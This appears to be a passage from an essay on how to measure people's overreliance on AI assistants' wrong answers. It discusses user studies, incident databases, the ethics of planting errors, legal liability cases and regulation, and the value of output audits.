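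A provider could instead ask volunteers for permission to study their conversations and contact them later. Four weeks after the visa question, it might ask, "Did your passport arrive in time?" Volunteers may be more careful than other users, so the result wouldn't apply to everyone. An outside auditor should be able to inspect how the provider chose the volunteers and counted the answers, because the provider benefits from a low number.

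### What incident reports add

Some evidence of real harm is already public. Ibrahim and colleagues counted an entry in the AI Incident Database as overreliance only if all three LLMs they used agreed that people had relied on an AI system without properly checking or supervising it. From 2015 to 2025, these incidents grew in number but remained a fairly steady share of all reported incidents, so the growth may reflect wider use of AI and more reporting rather than people becoming less careful.

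The database also covers systems other than LLMs. Blanchard and colleagues cite a separate database of court cases involving AI hallucinations, which had 1,434 entries in May 2026. Fake legal citations are relatively easy to confirm, because a judge or opposing lawyer can check whether the cited case exists.

Auditors can also use incident reports to choose what to test. For example, they could ask the assistant about refund deadlines, based on the Air Canada case, and whether travellers need any document besides a visa, based on the Puerto Rico case.

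### Planting errors in a live product

Planting errors in a live product would show how people behave when they have something at stake, but it would also put them at risk. If a provider told 1,000 travellers that a visa takes three weeks when it takes six, some of them would miss their flights. They would not have agreed to be given false information just by accepting the product's terms of use.

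If a provider plants an error in an assistant's answer to test how users respond, correcting it after a few minutes would reduce the risk without removing it. A traveller might already have posted an application based on the wrong answer or passed the answer on. The provider could plant only trivial errors, such as a wrong date in an answer about film history, but people's reactions to those may not show how they treat advice about money or health.

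Deployed assistants make enough mistakes that auditors don't need to introduce their own. Auditors can collect real errors and show them to volunteers, warning them beforehand that some information may be wrong and giving them the correct answers afterwards. The warning will probably make volunteers more careful, so the test may underestimate overreliance. An auditor who finds a dangerous error should report it immediately, even if fixing it spoils the experiment.

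A provider can also test an improvement without deliberately misleading anyone. It could include a link to the consulate's current processing times in a random half of its visa answers, then compare how many people in each group open the page or ask about the express service. If the link clearly helps, the provider should include it in every visa answer.

### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

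The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* held the airline responsible for its chatbot's answer, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. Moffatt's reliance on the answer mattered, but the case concerned harm already done to one customer, so nobody had to show how often the chatbot misled people.

Courts have treated lawyers differently. Blanchard and colleagues report that courts in several countries have sanctioned lawyers who submitted fake citations from AI, on the grounds that the lawyers should have checked them. A lawyer has a professional duty to verify citations, while an airline's customer can reasonably expect the airline to know its own refund rules.

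Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI and to make AI-generated content identifiable. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply from August 2026. A provider can meet them without knowing whether anyone acts on the assistant's errors. Labels may also do little to stop people from acting on those errors, since telling people that AI had written an answer barely changed their trust in Li and Aral's experiment.

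The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks, including risks to public health, and to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act. A test of how many people follow wrong health advice would be useful evidence for the risk assessment, but the Act doesn't specifically require one. These duties apply only to services the European Commission has designated, so they don't cover every chatbot.

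In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission began a campaign against deceptive claims about AI, and one company, DoNotPay, had to pay $193,000 for marketing its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence. A company that advertised better decisions, rather than accurate answers, might need evidence from users to support the claim. Otherwise, these rules let providers publish an error rate without measuring how the errors affect users.

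### Why output audits are still worth running

Output audits are much cheaper than user tests. Xu's team checked 98,020 claims from searches made over 40 days, while the medical trial needed 1,298 people to test three models. By the time a user trial is published, the provider may have replaced the model. Auditors can ask each assistant the same questions every week, which makes sudden changes easy to spot.

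Providers can also use output audits to find errors to fix, and fixing them protects even the people who never check answers. The news audit found that Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants had them in fewer than 25%. Google can see from this that Gemini's sourcing needs work without knowing how many people believed those answers.

Judging a provider only by how many users it misleads also risks crediting it for its users' work. Assistant A misleads 5% of its users instead of 10% because the other 5% catch its mistakes, often by spending time on checks that a more accurate assistant would make unnecessary. A's provider could also lower the number by telling people to check everything, then blame those who didn't. Air Canada made a similar defence when it argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website.

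Providers should therefore publish the rate of decisive errors alongside the share of users misled. They could audit outputs continuously and reserve user tests for major updates and for subjects such as health, money and travel, where one wrong claim can do serious harm. If an output audit shows that an assistant often gets visa processing times wrong, its provider should fix the problem at once, without waiting for a user test to measure the harm.
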